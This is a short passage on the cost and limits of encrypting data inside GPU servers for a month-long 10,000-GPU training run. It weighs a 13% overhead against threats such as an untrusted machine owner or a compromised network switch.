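If the 13% overhead measured on a single server applied to the whole job, encryption inside the servers would add about 940,000 GPU-hours to the 30-day run on 10,000 GPUs. This may be worthwhile for a company that trains on rented machines and doesn't trust their owner. It would be a bad way to deal with a compromised switch on the fabric, because NVLink encryption doesn't cover that traffic.

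The performance argument is strongest against full confidential computing across many nodes, at least until network cards and GPUs can exchange protected data directly. An operator who needs protection sooner could use the network cards to encrypt traffic between servers, though whoever controls a server could still read the data on it.
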